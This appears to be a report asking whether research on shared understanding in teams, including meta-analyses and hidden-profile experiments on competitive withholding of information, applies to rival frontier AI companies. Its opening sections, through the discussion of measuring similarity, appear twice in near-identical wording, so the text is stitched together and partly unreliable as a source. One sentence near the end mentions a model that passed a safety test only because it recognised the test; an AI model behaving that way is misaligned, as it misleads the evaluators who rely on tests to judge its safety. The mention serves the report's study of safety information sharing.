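# Whether findings about shared understanding in teams apply to rival AI developers

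## What team cognition research found, and which teams it studied

Team cognition is how knowledge is organised within a team, including what each member knows, how each member connects it, and how far that knowledge is similar across members or divided among them. Organisational psychologists took up the subject around 1990, when Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed that expert crews often coordinate without talking. They explained that people who understand the task and each other in much the same way can predict what a teammate will do next without asking. Hundreds of studies have followed, in cockpits, hospitals, control rooms and many university laboratories. On the whole, they support this idea, finding that teams whose members hold similar or well-divided knowledge tend to perform better.

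This finding seems useful to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Each company acts on its own beliefs about how dangerous the technology is, what its competitors are about to release, and what would happen if it slowed down. Where those beliefs conflict, two companies may rush because each fears the other, or one may run into a danger that another has already met. One might therefore recommend that they build a shared understanding, as good teams do.

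Frontier AI developers all gain if nobody causes a disaster, but they compete for customers, staff and the lead, so they are not a team. Game theorists call this mix of shared and competing interests a mixed-motive situation. The developers also guard what they know. Much the same is true of rival governments, and in part of the outside researchers who test the companies' models. Whether findings about teams apply to these groups depends on exactly what researchers found and whom they studied.

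### Five terms and one example

A mental model is a person's working picture of how the parts of a situation fit together. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) uses a definition from engineering psychology, in which a mental model lets a person describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing now, and predict what it will do next. In a looser sense, an organisation's mental model is the picture its decision makers act on.

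People have a shared mental model when their individual models are similar in content, even if those models are inaccurate. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus distinguish "congruence", the match between members' models, from "accuracy", the match with some target, usually an expert's model.

In a team with transactive memory, a concept the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced in the 1980s, members know different things, know who knows what, and can draw on one another's knowledge. Compatible mental models differ in content but lead the people who hold them to expectations and actions that fit together. Cross-understanding, a term from George Huber and Kyle Lewis (2010), means that each party accurately understands the other's mental model, whether or not it agrees with that model.

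For example, suppose two AI companies, North and South, each have a new model nearly ready for release. Both run the same test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and both models score high.

Suppose the managers of both companies think that a high score means real danger and that danger calls for delay. They have a shared mental model, but it may be wrong, since the test may measure only recall of textbooks.

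Now suppose that South's managers think the test is worthless, but expect the regulator to punish anyone who releases a model after a high score. North waits because of the danger and South because of the regulator. Each correctly expects the other to wait, so their mental models are compatible even though they aren't similar.

If North's managers also know why South is waiting, they have cross-understanding, even though they think South is mistaken about the test. This knowledge lets them predict that South will release its model on the day the regulator loses interest.

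Finally, suppose that North employs virologists and South employs people skilled at drawing hidden abilities out of a model. If each company knows about the other's experts and can ask them for help, the two have a transactive memory, although asking is the harder condition for competitors to meet.

The two companies can also have the same model of the risk without cross-understanding, which can be dangerous. Both may believe that the risk is real while each believes that the other does not care. Each may then release early for fear that the other will release first.

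Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017), note that the earlier review found more than 50 terms for versions of team cognition, and "compatible" often means only "similar". The terms here have the meanings given above.

### How researchers measure similarity

The standard way to compare two people's mental models is to collect paired judgments. The researcher lists concepts that matter to the task and asks each person separately how closely each pair is related. A list of *n* concepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 concepts require 105 judgments from each person. The researcher puts each person's answers in a matrix and correlates the two matrices cell by cell. The correlation is the measure of similarity.

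The managers of North and South might fill in such a form as follows if their models are compatible, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). The numbers are invented.

| Pair of concepts | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Test score and danger | 7 | 1 |
| Test score and delay | 6 | 6 |
| Test score and regulator | 2 | 7 |
| Danger and delay | 6 | 2 |
| Danger and regulator | 3 | 2 |
| Delay and regulator | 3 | 7 |

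The correlation between the two columns is about −.57, which correctly indicates that the companies have very dissimilar models. Yet both delay, and each foresees that the other will. Paired judgments therefore pick up similarity but miss compatibility. They also miss cross-understanding, because nobody asks North how South would fill in the form. An investigator could ask this and compare North's guess with South's real answers, but the team studies did not do so.

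One common program tests whether two matrices match better than chance by shuffling the labels of the concepts many times. Another, Pathfinder, reduces each matrix to a network of its strongest links and then compares the networks. Researchers can instead use an ordinary questionnaire, on which members rate statements about the task or the team from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then check how closely the members' answers match.

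The choice of measurement technique matters. In a companion paper on method, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled 23 studies of 1,511 groups and sorted them by technique. They looked at team performance and at team process, meaning what members do together (planning, coordinating, covering for one another). Similarity in paired judgments correlated at .27 with process. Similarity in questionnaire answers correlated at −.05, which is effectively zero, though this figure comes from only five correlations that vary widely. For performance, every technique gave a positive correlation, with .23 for paired judgments and .39 for questionnaires.

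I would not rely much on any one of those numbers, but the contrast on process is a reason for caution when studying rivals.

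## What team cognition research found, and which teams it studied

Team cognition is how working knowledge is organised within a team, including what each member knows, how each member connects that knowledge, and how far it is shared or divided among them. Organisational psychologists took up the subject around 1990, when Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed that expert crews often coordinate without talking. They explained that people who understand the task and each other in similar ways can predict what their teammates will do next, so they don't need to ask. Hundreds of studies have followed, in cockpits, hospitals, control rooms and a great many university laboratories. On the whole, they support this explanation, finding that teams whose members hold similar or well-divided knowledge tend to perform better.

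This finding seems useful to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Each acts on its beliefs about how dangerous the technology is, what its competitors are about to release, and what would happen if it slowed down. When those beliefs conflict, two companies may rush because they fear each other, or one may run into a danger that another has already encountered. One might therefore recommend that they build a shared understanding, as good teams do.

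Frontier AI developers are not a team. They all gain if nobody causes a disaster, but they compete for customers, staff and the lead, which game theorists call a mixed-motive situation. They also guard what they know. The same is largely true of rival governments, and partly true of the outside researchers who test the companies' models. Whether the findings about teams apply to these parties depends on what researchers found and whom they studied.

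### Five terms and one example

A mental model is a person's working understanding of how the parts of a situation fit together. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) uses a definition from earlier psychology, in which a mental model lets a person describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing now, and predict what it will do next. An organisation has a mental model in a looser sense, which is the understanding its decision makers act on.

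People have a shared mental model when their individual models are similar in content, even if those models are inaccurate. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus use "congruence" for the match between members' models and "accuracy" for the match with a target, usually an expert's model.

Transactive memory, a concept the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced in the 1980s, is a division of knowledge in which members know different things, know who knows what, and can draw on one another's knowledge. Compatible mental models differ in content but lead the people who hold them to expect and do things that fit together. Cross-understanding, a term from George Huber and Kyle Lewis (2010), means that each party accurately understands the other's mental model, whether or not it agrees with that model.

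In a hypothetical example, two AI companies, North and South, each have a new model nearly ready for release. Both run the same test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and both models score high.

If the managers of both companies think that a high test score means real danger, and that danger calls for delay, they have a shared mental model. That model may still be wrong, since the test may measure only recall of textbooks.

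Now suppose that South's managers think the test is worthless, but expect the regulator to punish anyone who releases a model after a high score. North still waits because of the danger, while South waits because of the regulator. Each correctly expects the other to wait, so their mental models are compatible without being similar.

If North's managers also know why South is waiting, they have cross-understanding on this point, even though they think South is wrong about the test. They can then foresee that South will release its model on the day the regulator loses interest, which would otherwise surprise them.

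Finally, suppose North employs virologists and South employs people skilled at drawing hidden abilities out of a model. If each company knows this and can ask the other for help, the two have a transactive memory. For competitors, asking for help is harder than knowing who has which expertise.

Similarity without cross-understanding is also possible, and it can be dangerous. Both companies may have the same model of the risk and believe it is real, while each believes that the other does not care. Each may then still release early for fear of the other.

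Researchers in this field do not use terms consistently. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017), note that the 2010 review found more than 50 terms for versions of team cognition, and "compatible" often means only "similar". In this report, the terms have the meanings given above.

### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers commonly measure how similar two people's mental models are by collecting paired judgments. The researcher picks a list of concepts that matter to the task and asks each person, separately, how closely each pair of concepts is related. With *n* concepts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 concepts require 105 judgments from each person. The researcher puts each person's answers in a matrix and uses the cell-by-cell correlation between the two matrices as the measure of similarity.

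The managers of North and South might fill in such a form as follows if their models are compatible, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). The numbers are invented.

| Pair of concepts | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Test score and danger | 7 | 1 |
| Test score and delay | 6 | 6 |
| Test score and regulator | 2 | 7 |
| Danger and delay | 6 | 2 |
| Danger and regulator | 3 | 2 |
| Delay and regulator | 3 | 7 |

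The correlation between the two columns is about −.57, which correctly indicates that the companies have very dissimilar models. Yet both delay, and each foresees that the other will. Paired judgments therefore measure similarity but miss compatibility. They also miss cross-understanding, because nobody asks North how South would fill in the form. An investigator could ask this and compare North's guess with South's real answers, but the usual measure doesn't include this step.

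One common program tests whether two matrices match better than chance by repeatedly shuffling the concept labels. Another, Pathfinder, reduces each matrix to a network of its strongest links and then compares the networks. A simpler alternative is a questionnaire. Members rate statements about the task or the team from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher checks how closely their answers match.

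The choice of measurement technique affects the results. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a companion paper on method, pooled 23 studies of 1,511 groups and sorted them by technique. It examined team performance and team process, meaning what members do together (planning, coordinating, covering for one another). Similarity in paired judgments had a correlation of .27 with process. Similarity in questionnaire answers had essentially no correlation with process (−.05), though this figure comes from only five correlations that vary widely. Similarity correlated positively with performance under every technique, including paired judgments (.23) and questionnaires (.39).

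None of those numbers is strong evidence on its own, but the contrast on process should caution anyone who wants to study rivals. Agreement on a rating scale is easy to collect and may have little to do with how people coordinate. The closest thing to cross-understanding in this literature has a similar weakness. One questionnaire that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote includes the item "I understand the other parties' problems and solutions". Someone who agrees with it believes that he understands the other side, but the item doesn't test whether he does.

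Paired judgments are better evidence but harder to collect. They take time, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concede that they are least practical in settings like disaster response and combat, where mental models probably matter most. Competitors would also have a reason to refuse the form or slant their answers, because a completed form would show the other company how their management thinks.

### What the pooled studies found

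Most of the evidence comes from three meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give larger studies more weight. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus averaged 60 correlations between team cognition and performance, drawn from a collection of 65 studies with about 18,000 participants. The average was .33, or .38 after correcting for measurement error. Unreliable measures make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. An increase from .33 to .38 is what this formula gives if both measures have a reliability of about .87.

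*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) pooled many more studies, 107 in all, covering 7,778 teams, and found a corrected correlation of .35.

A correlation of .35 means that team cognition accounts for about 12% of the variation in performance. If both follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, about 61 in 100 of the teams in the better half on team cognition will also be in the better half on performance, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no connection. That is a respectable effect by the standards of research on teams. Niler and colleagues estimate that, across different sorts of team, four-fifths of the true correlations lie between .16 and .54.

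Team cognition helps predict team performance even after accounting for cohesion (how attached members are to the team) and process. In DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's analysis, cohesion and process together accounted for 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. When Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues repeated the analysis on the larger collection, the figure rose from about 12% to about 17%.

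Both later collections start from the studies in the 2010 one and add to them, so the three papers are not independent confirmations. The 2017 and 2021 papers seem to use almost the same performance data, since each averages 107 correlations and their team totals differ by three. (The 2017 paper's table gives 7,775 teams, but its text gives 4,943.) The papers support the conclusion that the average held up while the literature nearly doubled.

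Findings conflict on whether similar knowledge or well-divided knowledge helps a team more, which matters here because rivals might manage only one. In the 2010 analysis, divided knowledge (transactive memory) had a correlation of .44 with performance, and similar knowledge (shared mental models) had one of .32. The update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, with twice as many studies, reversed the order, with .39 for shared mental models and .29 for transactive memory. They suggest that work has changed, and that today's specialised, scattered teams depend more on a common view of the problem. That may be right, but studies of transactive memory mostly use questionnaires while studies of shared mental models often use paired judgments, so the comparison doesn't separate the kind of knowledge from the way it was measured. Because the order also changed as studies were added, these results don't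 justify advising rivals to prefer one kind of knowledge over the other.

Most of these figures are correlations, and a team may come to see things alike because it does well. Niler and colleagues leave open which causes which, but point out that many of the studies were experiments or followed teams over time. In the 2010 collection, the correlation was higher when a supervisor or the team itself judged performance (.44) than when there was an objective score, such as the number of targets destroyed (.31). Some of the difference may come from raters giving higher marks to teams that seem harmonious.

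### Teams without a leader, and teams that work apart

We can learn little about rivals from averages over all teams, because rivals have no common boss and rarely sit in one room. The work of Niler and colleagues is more relevant because it examines moderators, the conditions under which the link between cognition and performance is stronger or weaker. Their main idea is that other supports can substitute for team cognition. A team with a clear leader can follow the leader, and a team of similar people can rely on habits they already share. Where such supports are missing, the members' knowledge of the task and of each other should matter more. If that is right, rivals should need this knowledge more than other teams do.

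Three of their conditions bear on the case directly.

| Condition | Level | Corrected correlation | Correlations pooled | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority differentiation | Low | .35 | 74 | .30 to .39 |
| | High | .28 | 13 | .16 to .40 |
| External interdependence | High | .41 | 17 | .33 to .49 |
| | Low | .32 | 66 | .27 to .38 |
| Temporal dispersion | Low | .36 | 70 | .31 to .41 |
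| | High | .22 | 6 | .05 to .39 |

Authority differentiation is low when a team largely manages itself and high when it has a clear formal leader. Team cognition mattered somewhat more in self-managing teams (.35) than in teams with a leader (.28), as the idea of substitution predicts. This is the closest the research comes to testing what happens without a boss, but the result is shaky. Niler and colleagues count two groups as different if one group's estimate falls outside the other's confidence interval. The groups differ by this rule because the estimate for teams with a leader falls outside the interval for self-managing teams, but the estimate for self-managing teams lies well inside the interval for teams with a leader.

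Authority explains no further variation once Niler and colleagues control for two differences between the studies. Some studies measured perceptions with rating scales, while others measured the structure of knowledge, for instance with paired judgments. The studies also differed in whether they looked at similar or divided knowledge. When Niler and colleagues split the studies by type of measure, the correlation with rating scales was .50 in self-managing teams and .35 in teams with a leader. With structural measures it was .22 and .26, a negligible difference. So any advantage of leaderless teams is limited to teams whose members answer rating scales alike or report a shared understanding.

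Even this split is hard to rely on, because its counts do not match those in the main comparison. The main comparison has 74 correlations from self-managing teams and 13 from teams with a leader, while the split has 30 and 59. The number of teams with a leader also rises from 664 to 4,294. Swapping the labels in one of the tables would not reconcile the counts. The paper's text also reports the statistical interaction behind the split as significant at the 1% level, but the table marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

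External interdependence is high when a team relies heavily on people outside it, like a product team that has to fit its decisions to those of other teams. The difference here (.41 against .32) is better supported because each estimate falls outside the other's interval, though it too weakens to borderline significance under the controls. The studies measured knowledge *inside* the team, so the finding is that a team with many outside ties benefits more from shared understanding among its own members. Applied to AI, this concerns the staff of one company and is not evidence about understanding between that company and its competitors, even though frontier developers depend on one another in many ways.

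Temporal dispersion is high when members mostly work at different times. Cognition matters more when dispersion is low. The paper's table gives a correlation of .36 for teams that work at the same time and .22 for teams that do not. The pattern for distance is similar, with .35 for teams in one place, .27 for teams spread over several, and .23 for teams that share a location but communicate through computers. The abstract can be misread as saying that dispersed teams gain most, because it lists the conditions under which cognition matters most as "low authority differentiation (r = .35), temporal dispersion (r = .36), and geographic dispersion". The word "low" applies to all three.

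Niler and colleagues had predicted the opposite, reasoning that members who seldom meet have fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding, so their mental models should matter more. To keep the idea of substitution, they propose that scattered teams rely on technology, such as shared documents and message logs, which partly replaces shared knowledge. Alternatively, teams that must be in one room may do work that needs close mutual anticipation, like surgery or combat. Either explanation could be true, but both were proposed after the result was known.

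The figure of .22 rests on six correlations, so a few new studies could change it. Still, dispersion in time and dispersion in distance are the only conditions of this sort that clearly explain extra variation after the controls, adding 7 and 5 percentage points respectively. Rival companies resemble dispersed teams at least in that each works in its own buildings, on its own schedule, and rarely meets the others. The moderator with the best statistical support therefore suggests a weaker link for parties like them, and the effect of the one that suggests a stronger link disappears once the controls are included.

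### What nobody coded

Niler and colleagues coded seven features of each team: the mix of social backgrounds, the mix of expertise, authority, how long the team had been together, external interdependence, and dispersion in time and in space. None of these covers whether members' goals conflict, which is understandable because such conflict is rare in the teams studied. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus included only studies of teams in their paper on measurement, and they define teams as groups whose members "share a common goal" and must cooperate to reach it. This definition is standard, and anyone who uses it will exclude most groups of rivals from the analysis.

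Of the 22 reports that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list, 15 used undergraduates, most of them in flight simulators, tank battles and other computer games in which the whole crew wins or loses together. The rest include air traffic controllers, combat teams from the Singapore armed forces, and top managers of technology firms. Only one report had participants negotiate over several issues, and an average across the reports cannot reveal the result of a single study.

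The larger 2010 review offers the best clue to how close the studied teams came to having divided interests. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus graded each study by how much the members depended on one another. No studies fell in the low grade, where people worked mainly alone for individual goals and rewards. In the moderate grade, which mixed individual and team goals, the correlation between cognition and performance was .39, against .33 in the high grade. This slightly supports applying the findings to rival developers, since adding individual goals did not visibly weaken the correlation. But companies that each want to be first have conflicting goals, because only one can succeed, whereas two salespeople with separate bonuses can both earn them.

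Team cognition researchers have partly tested the absence of a leader, with an unstable result, but have not tested conflict of interest. Experiments in which members compete and studies of negotiators' mental models belong to separate literatures.

### Three questions in place of one

It makes sense to ask simply whether shared understanding improves a team's performance, but for rivals that becomes three questions, which can have different answers.

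Rivals' mental models of each other and their situation may not converge. Team members usually want to understand each other, and trainers help them with briefings, joint planning and practice in one another's jobs. A rival may withhold facts or plant false ones. Even for ordinary teams, Niler and colleagues note that far more studies examine the consequences of shared mental models than their causes.

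Team researchers distinguish knowledge about the task (equipment, procedures, what has to happen when) from knowledge about the team (who does what, how members will act). In the update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, knowledge about the team correlated slightly more strongly with performance (.36) than knowledge about the task did (.30). For rival AI companies, shared knowledge about the task would include how a dangerous capability shows itself and which tests detect it. Knowledge about the team would mean knowing what a competitor can do and intends to do, which is what a company has most reason to hide. Rivals also cannot share some of what a team's mental model contains. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues give the example of a sales team whose members all regard the same profit figure as success. Competitors cannot adopt a common definition of success in this way, even if they know each other's.

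A team has one performance score, so convergence that raises it helps the team. Niler and colleagues coded performance as the attainment of the team's goal, whether the evidence was a supervisor's rating, dollars earned or targets eliminated. Rivals share no such score. The outcomes are North's success, South's success and the safety of everybody else, and a change in what the companies know about each other can raise one while lowering another. For example, two petrol stations on opposite corners may have such a good shared model of each other's pricing that both keep prices high without communicating, which raises their profits but harms drivers.

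## Groups whose members are rewarded for beating each other

Social psychologists can use a sentence of instructions to create the conflict of interest that team researchers left out. They give a small group a problem, hand each member a set of facts, and tell the members either to solve it together or to compete to solve it first. Because the experimenters know which facts each member started with, they can count the facts each member shares and withholds.

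### A problem that no member can solve alone

Much of this research uses the hidden profile, a task that Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to choose among several options. Every member starts with the same shared information, and each piece of unshared information is given to only one member. The experimenters distribute the facts so that each member's own set favours a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the members combine what they know.

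In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) built such a task around a collision between two cars and a motorcycle on a dark, narrow road. Three investigators must name the guilty person. Mr X was going home in the first car with his 17-year-old son, after several glasses of spirits at dinner. Mrs Y, who had held a licence for only a year, was in the second car, which had faulty lights. Mr Z was speeding on the motorcycle to see his sick father. All three investigators know this, and each has three clues that the others lack.

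Investigator 1 knows that the guilty person was driving a car, that the car's owner had been drinking, and that the driver was not paying attention, which suggests Mr X. Investigator 2 knows that the guilty person is under 30, lacked experience and did not see the others coming, which suggests Mrs Y. Investigator 3 knows that the guilty person is a man, that he was driving at 110 km/h, and that his father is indirectly to blame, which suggests Mr Z.

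Three of these nine clues are enough to settle the case.

| Clue | Who has it | Mr X | Mrs Y | Mr Z | Mr X's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was driving a car | Investigator 1 | possible | possible | cleared | possible |
| Is under 30 | Investigator 2 | cleared | possible | possible | possible |
| Is a man | Investigator 3 | possible | cleared | possible | possible |

Each investigator holds the clue that clears a colleague's suspect. When those three clues are combined, only the son remains, and the other clues fit him too. He lacked experience because he was too young for a licence, and his father is indirectly to blame, presumably for letting him drive. In pilot tests, 83% of people who had every clue chose the son, while about 70% of those who had only one investigator's clues chose the suspect those clues suggest.

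Groups do badly at hidden-profile tasks, in which the relevant facts are split among members, even when nobody has told them to compete. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of these tasks in 2012 and found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision than when every member had all the facts.

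Groups mention shared facts more often partly because more members can bring them up. Suppose each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact known to only one member then has a 40% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a chance of 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. According to one meta-analysis in the review *Cooperation Versus Competition Effects on Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision-Making* (Toma and Butera, 2015), real groups favour shared facts only about half as strongly as this kind of model predicts. People also seem to value a fact more when others already know it, and they prefer facts that support the option they already favour.

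In 2004 Gwen Wittenbaum, Andrea Hollingshead and Isabel Botero questioned the assumption behind these experiments that members cooperate because the task requires it. Members may also want to do well personally, and a member who wants to look clever or gain status has a reason to withhold a useful fact. Some members who seemed to forget facts might therefore have withheld them on purpose.

But strategic withholding can't explain every failure to share information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009) gave all group members the same preferences and offered them money, so that nobody had a reason to hide anything. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Rivals who fail to pool what they know may therefore be failing for the same reasons as groups with no rivalry. Isolating the effect of rivalry requires comparing cooperating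 and competing groups on the same task.

### What an instruction to compete changes

Toma and Butera made this comparison twice with the road accident, first with 30 groups of three psychology students and then with 28 groups of students from various subjects. The experimenters told half the groups that their goal was to decide jointly. They told each member of the other groups to outperform the others by being the first to offer the best solution, which the member then wrote on paper that the others could not see. Nobody won money or a prize. The experimenters also told members which of their clues the others lacked, so an omission was less likely to be an oversight.

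| | Experiment 1, cooperating | Experiment 1, competing | Experiment 2, cooperating | Experiment 2, competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared clues as a share of all information mentioned | 65% | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| Statements ruling out a suspect, per group | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Groups in which all three members named the son | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups in which at least one member did | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

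In the first experiment, the instruction accounted for 36% of the variation among groups in the share of unshared clues, and in the second it accounted for 37%. For statements ruling out a suspect, the figures were 19% and 33%. These are very large effects for psychology. Experiments with so few groups tend to overestimate the effects they find, but the second experiment reproduced the results of the first.

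Competing members mentioned shared facts slightly more often than cooperating members did in the first experiment and slightly less often in the second, but neither difference was statistically reliable. So competitors withheld information selectively, holding back the facts that the others could not get elsewhere.

Members of competing groups still shared some of their unshared clues. Groups in the first experiment brought up an average of 6.8 of the nine unshared clues, counting both kinds of group. Even if every cooperating group brought up all nine, the competing groups must have averaged at least 4.7. Much of the difference seems to lie in repetition, which matters because people can easily miss a fact that someone mentions once, in a hurry. Cooperating groups mentioned each unshared clue 2.4 times on average, and competing groups 1.3 times. The paper calls these figures proportions,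 but a proportion cannot exceed 1, so they presumably include repeats.

The differences between groups in these experiments may partly reflect how long they talked. A competing group had to stop as soon as one member handed in an answer, so in the first experiment it talked for 131 seconds on average, against 216 seconds for a cooperating group. Toma and Butera reply that the first member of a cooperating group to name a decision also took 131 seconds. But cooperating groups then talked for almost another minute and a half, in which they could rule out more suspects. They made about 1.2 statements ruling out suspects per minute and competing groups made about 0.7, so the gap is smaller than the totals suggest. Stopping early may even make the design a better match for AI developers, since a race also cuts discussion short.

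Toma and Butera conclude that competing groups decided poorly because they ruled out few suspects, not because they withheld clues. In a statistical model that included both measures, only ruling out suspects reliably predicted a correct answer. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 58 groups, in which the estimated effect of pooling clues was large but very imprecise. The two measures also overlap, because a member who says Mrs Y is innocent because the guilty person is a man both pools a clue and rules out a suspect.

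A weaker conclusion does hold up: a fact does little good unless someone uses it to challenge an answer that someone already prefers. Competition seems to interfere with such challenges as well. In another experiment described in Toma and Butera's review, people first made a decision and then rated the value of their own and other members' information. People told to compete rated their own information above everyone else's, whether or not the other information supported their decision. They also kept their initial wrong decisions, while people told to cooperate moved toward better ones. If AI companies behave the same way, North may dismiss a sound warning from South because it comes from South.

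### Withholding, lying and looking helpful

A hidden profile makes motives hard to test because the experimenter can't easily tell whether a member who fails to mention a fact concealed it or merely thought it unimportant. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) therefore devised the information pooling game, described in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do*. For each fact, players know whether the others already have it and whether it matters, and they decide whether to reveal, withhold or falsify it.

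In one version, the players had to photograph celebrities, and each knew some of the facts about where and when the celebrities would appear. Some players were rewarded for the number of pictures the whole group took, and others for the number they took themselves. Over three experiments, players who cared about the group consistently and honestly revealed their important private facts, while selfish players concealed these facts or lied about them. According to Toma and Butera's review, the selfish players lied most about facts that only they knew. They also falsified unimportant facts, perhaps to confuse the others about what mattered.

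Reporting a false safety test result does more damage than withholding the result. If South withholds it, North's mental model has a gap that North may know about. If South reports a false result, North's model is wrong and North has no reason to look further.

De Vreeze and Matschke (2017), in *Keeping up appearances*, used the same game in three studies to see what people do when they dislike their group but still depend on it. In the first study, 55 students each received 12 clues to which grave held a treasure. An important clue ruled out 64 graves and an unimportant one ruled out four. Before the game, the students gave their opinions on a vegetarian day in the university cafeteria, then saw invented opinions from the rest of their group. Students whose group seemed to disagree with them withheld an average of 1.3 of their three important private clues, compared with 0.75 for students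 whose group seemed to agree. This effect is modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation, but the disagreement was also minor.

De Vreeze and Matschke had also predicted that disaffected members would share more of the important facts that everyone already had, to hide what they were doing. The first study did not support this. Disaffected members shared 1.9 such clues and contented members 2.25, a difference that is not reliable and is the opposite of what was predicted. *Keeping up appearances* does report that, in all three studies, disaffected members shared important public facts most and important private facts least. Toma and Butera likewise suggest that competitors repeat common knowledge to look cooperative and get others to share what they know. That may be so, but people may also repeat common knowledge because they lose nothing by it, whatever they feel about the group.

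In 2013, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues tested whether groups do better when everybody knows who the experts are, as in a transactive memory. They gave groups a hidden profile task and openly declared some members to be experts. Expertise helped members share information when they had cooperative goals, but when they had competitive goals, declared experts pooled and repeated even less unshared information than other members. In their review, Toma and Butera attribute this to experts belittling others' competence because they feel their own is under threat. A directory of who knows what will therefore not by itself give rivals a working transactive memory, and it could make the people listed in it more guarded.

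### Two motives

*Motivated information processing in group judgment and decision making* (de Dreu, Nijstad and van Knippenberg, 2008) gives the most widely used explanation of these results. In its model, two separate motives govern what a group does with information. Epistemic motivation, a person's willingness to put effort into understanding a problem thoroughly, determines how deeply they look for and think about information. Social motivation, a person's preference about how outcomes are divided between themselves and the others, determines which information they attend to, remember and pass on.

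The two motives vary independently. A cooperative member who makes little effort will pass on whatever comes to mind, which is mostly what everyone already knows, while a competitive member who makes a great effort will work out which fact is worth most to the others and withhold it. Frontier developers employ many people to think hard about both the technology and the competition. Under the model, we would therefore expect them to withhold information carefully and selectively, and more intelligence or analysis would not prevent this.

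Toma and Butera argue that competition makes people withhold information because it makes them mistrust each other. In their second experiment, members of competing groups reported more mistrust, and once the statistical model included mistrust, the instruction to compete no longer had a reliable effect of its own on pooling information or ruling out suspects. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Members answered the questions about mistrust after the discussion, so an unpleasant discussion could have produced the mistrust. One of the three questions was also "Were you hesitant in communicating information?", which comes close to asking people whether they had withheld anything.

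Separate experiments make the role of fear more credible. In Steinel and De Dreu's *Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making* (2004), people sent information to a decision maker whose choice would affect them both. They gave less accurate and more false information when the decision maker was competitive, especially if they were not selfish themselves. So a company that sincerely wants the whole industry to be safe might still mislead a competitor it regards as ruthless.

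Toma and Butera's review also cites experiments in which people who wanted to outperform a partner gave that partner less accurate information and made more use of the good information they received. A wish to exploit the partner explained this behaviour, and that motive calls for a different remedy from fear. If North withholds information because it fears that South will take advantage, evidence of South's good faith should help. But if North wants to take advantage of South, the same evidence makes South a more attractive target. Student experiments can show that both motives occur, but not which is stronger in a particular company.

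### More alike and no better informed

Suppose the three investigators of the road accident talk only about what they all know, such as the darkness, the drinking, the faulty lights and the speeding. They hear the same facts repeatedly from one another. If a researcher then collected paired judgments from them, their answers would probably be more similar than before, because all three would link the accident to the same few circumstances. But none of them would have learned that the guilty person is under 30, is a man or was driving a car.

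This inference follows closely from Toma and Butera's results, although they did not measure similarity. Competition reduced the exchange of unshared facts but left the exchange of shared facts roughly unchanged. Shared arguments are also more likely to be repeated once someone has made them, as *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes, and people are poor at discounting repetition.

Among AI companies, the shared facts would include published papers, public test results and well-known incidents. Representatives who discuss these at a conference may leave with very similar views of the risk. If they do, measuring agreement before and after the conference would show progress even if nobody mentioned the unshared facts, such as a training run that went wrong for reasons nobody understood, or a test that a model passed only because it recognised the test. A better measure of the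 meeting's usefulness would be what each company learned from it.

### From student groups to AI companies

Toma and Butera say in their review that most of the evidence comes from ad hoc groups working on tasks that mattered little to their members. AI companies differ from such groups in several ways, some of which make the findings more likely to apply to them and others less likely.

Mild rivalry was enough to produce the effects above (on a nine-point scale of perceived competition, the competing students averaged only 2.0 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second), so AI companies with billions at risk would probably guard their commercial secrets much more closely. A warning about a common danger is different, because the company that gives it may gain as much as those that receive it. In an experiment by Kimmerle and colleagues that the review describes, people were especially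 reluctant to contribute information that would benefit others more than themselves. A company might therefore disclose that a safety test is unreliable, which helps everyone, but hide how it found out if that would expose a weakness in its own model.

The students were strangers who would not deal with each other again. AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, and many of their researchers have worked together or moved from one company to another. This should favour sharing, since a company that withholds information now may receive none later. But companies can only punish an omission they notice, and they don't know about the facts that others have kept from them. Reputation may therefore encourage companies to appear open, which they can easily do by sharing facts that are already public. Reputation also matters less to a company that thinks it is about to win the race outright and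 won't need its competitors' goodwill.

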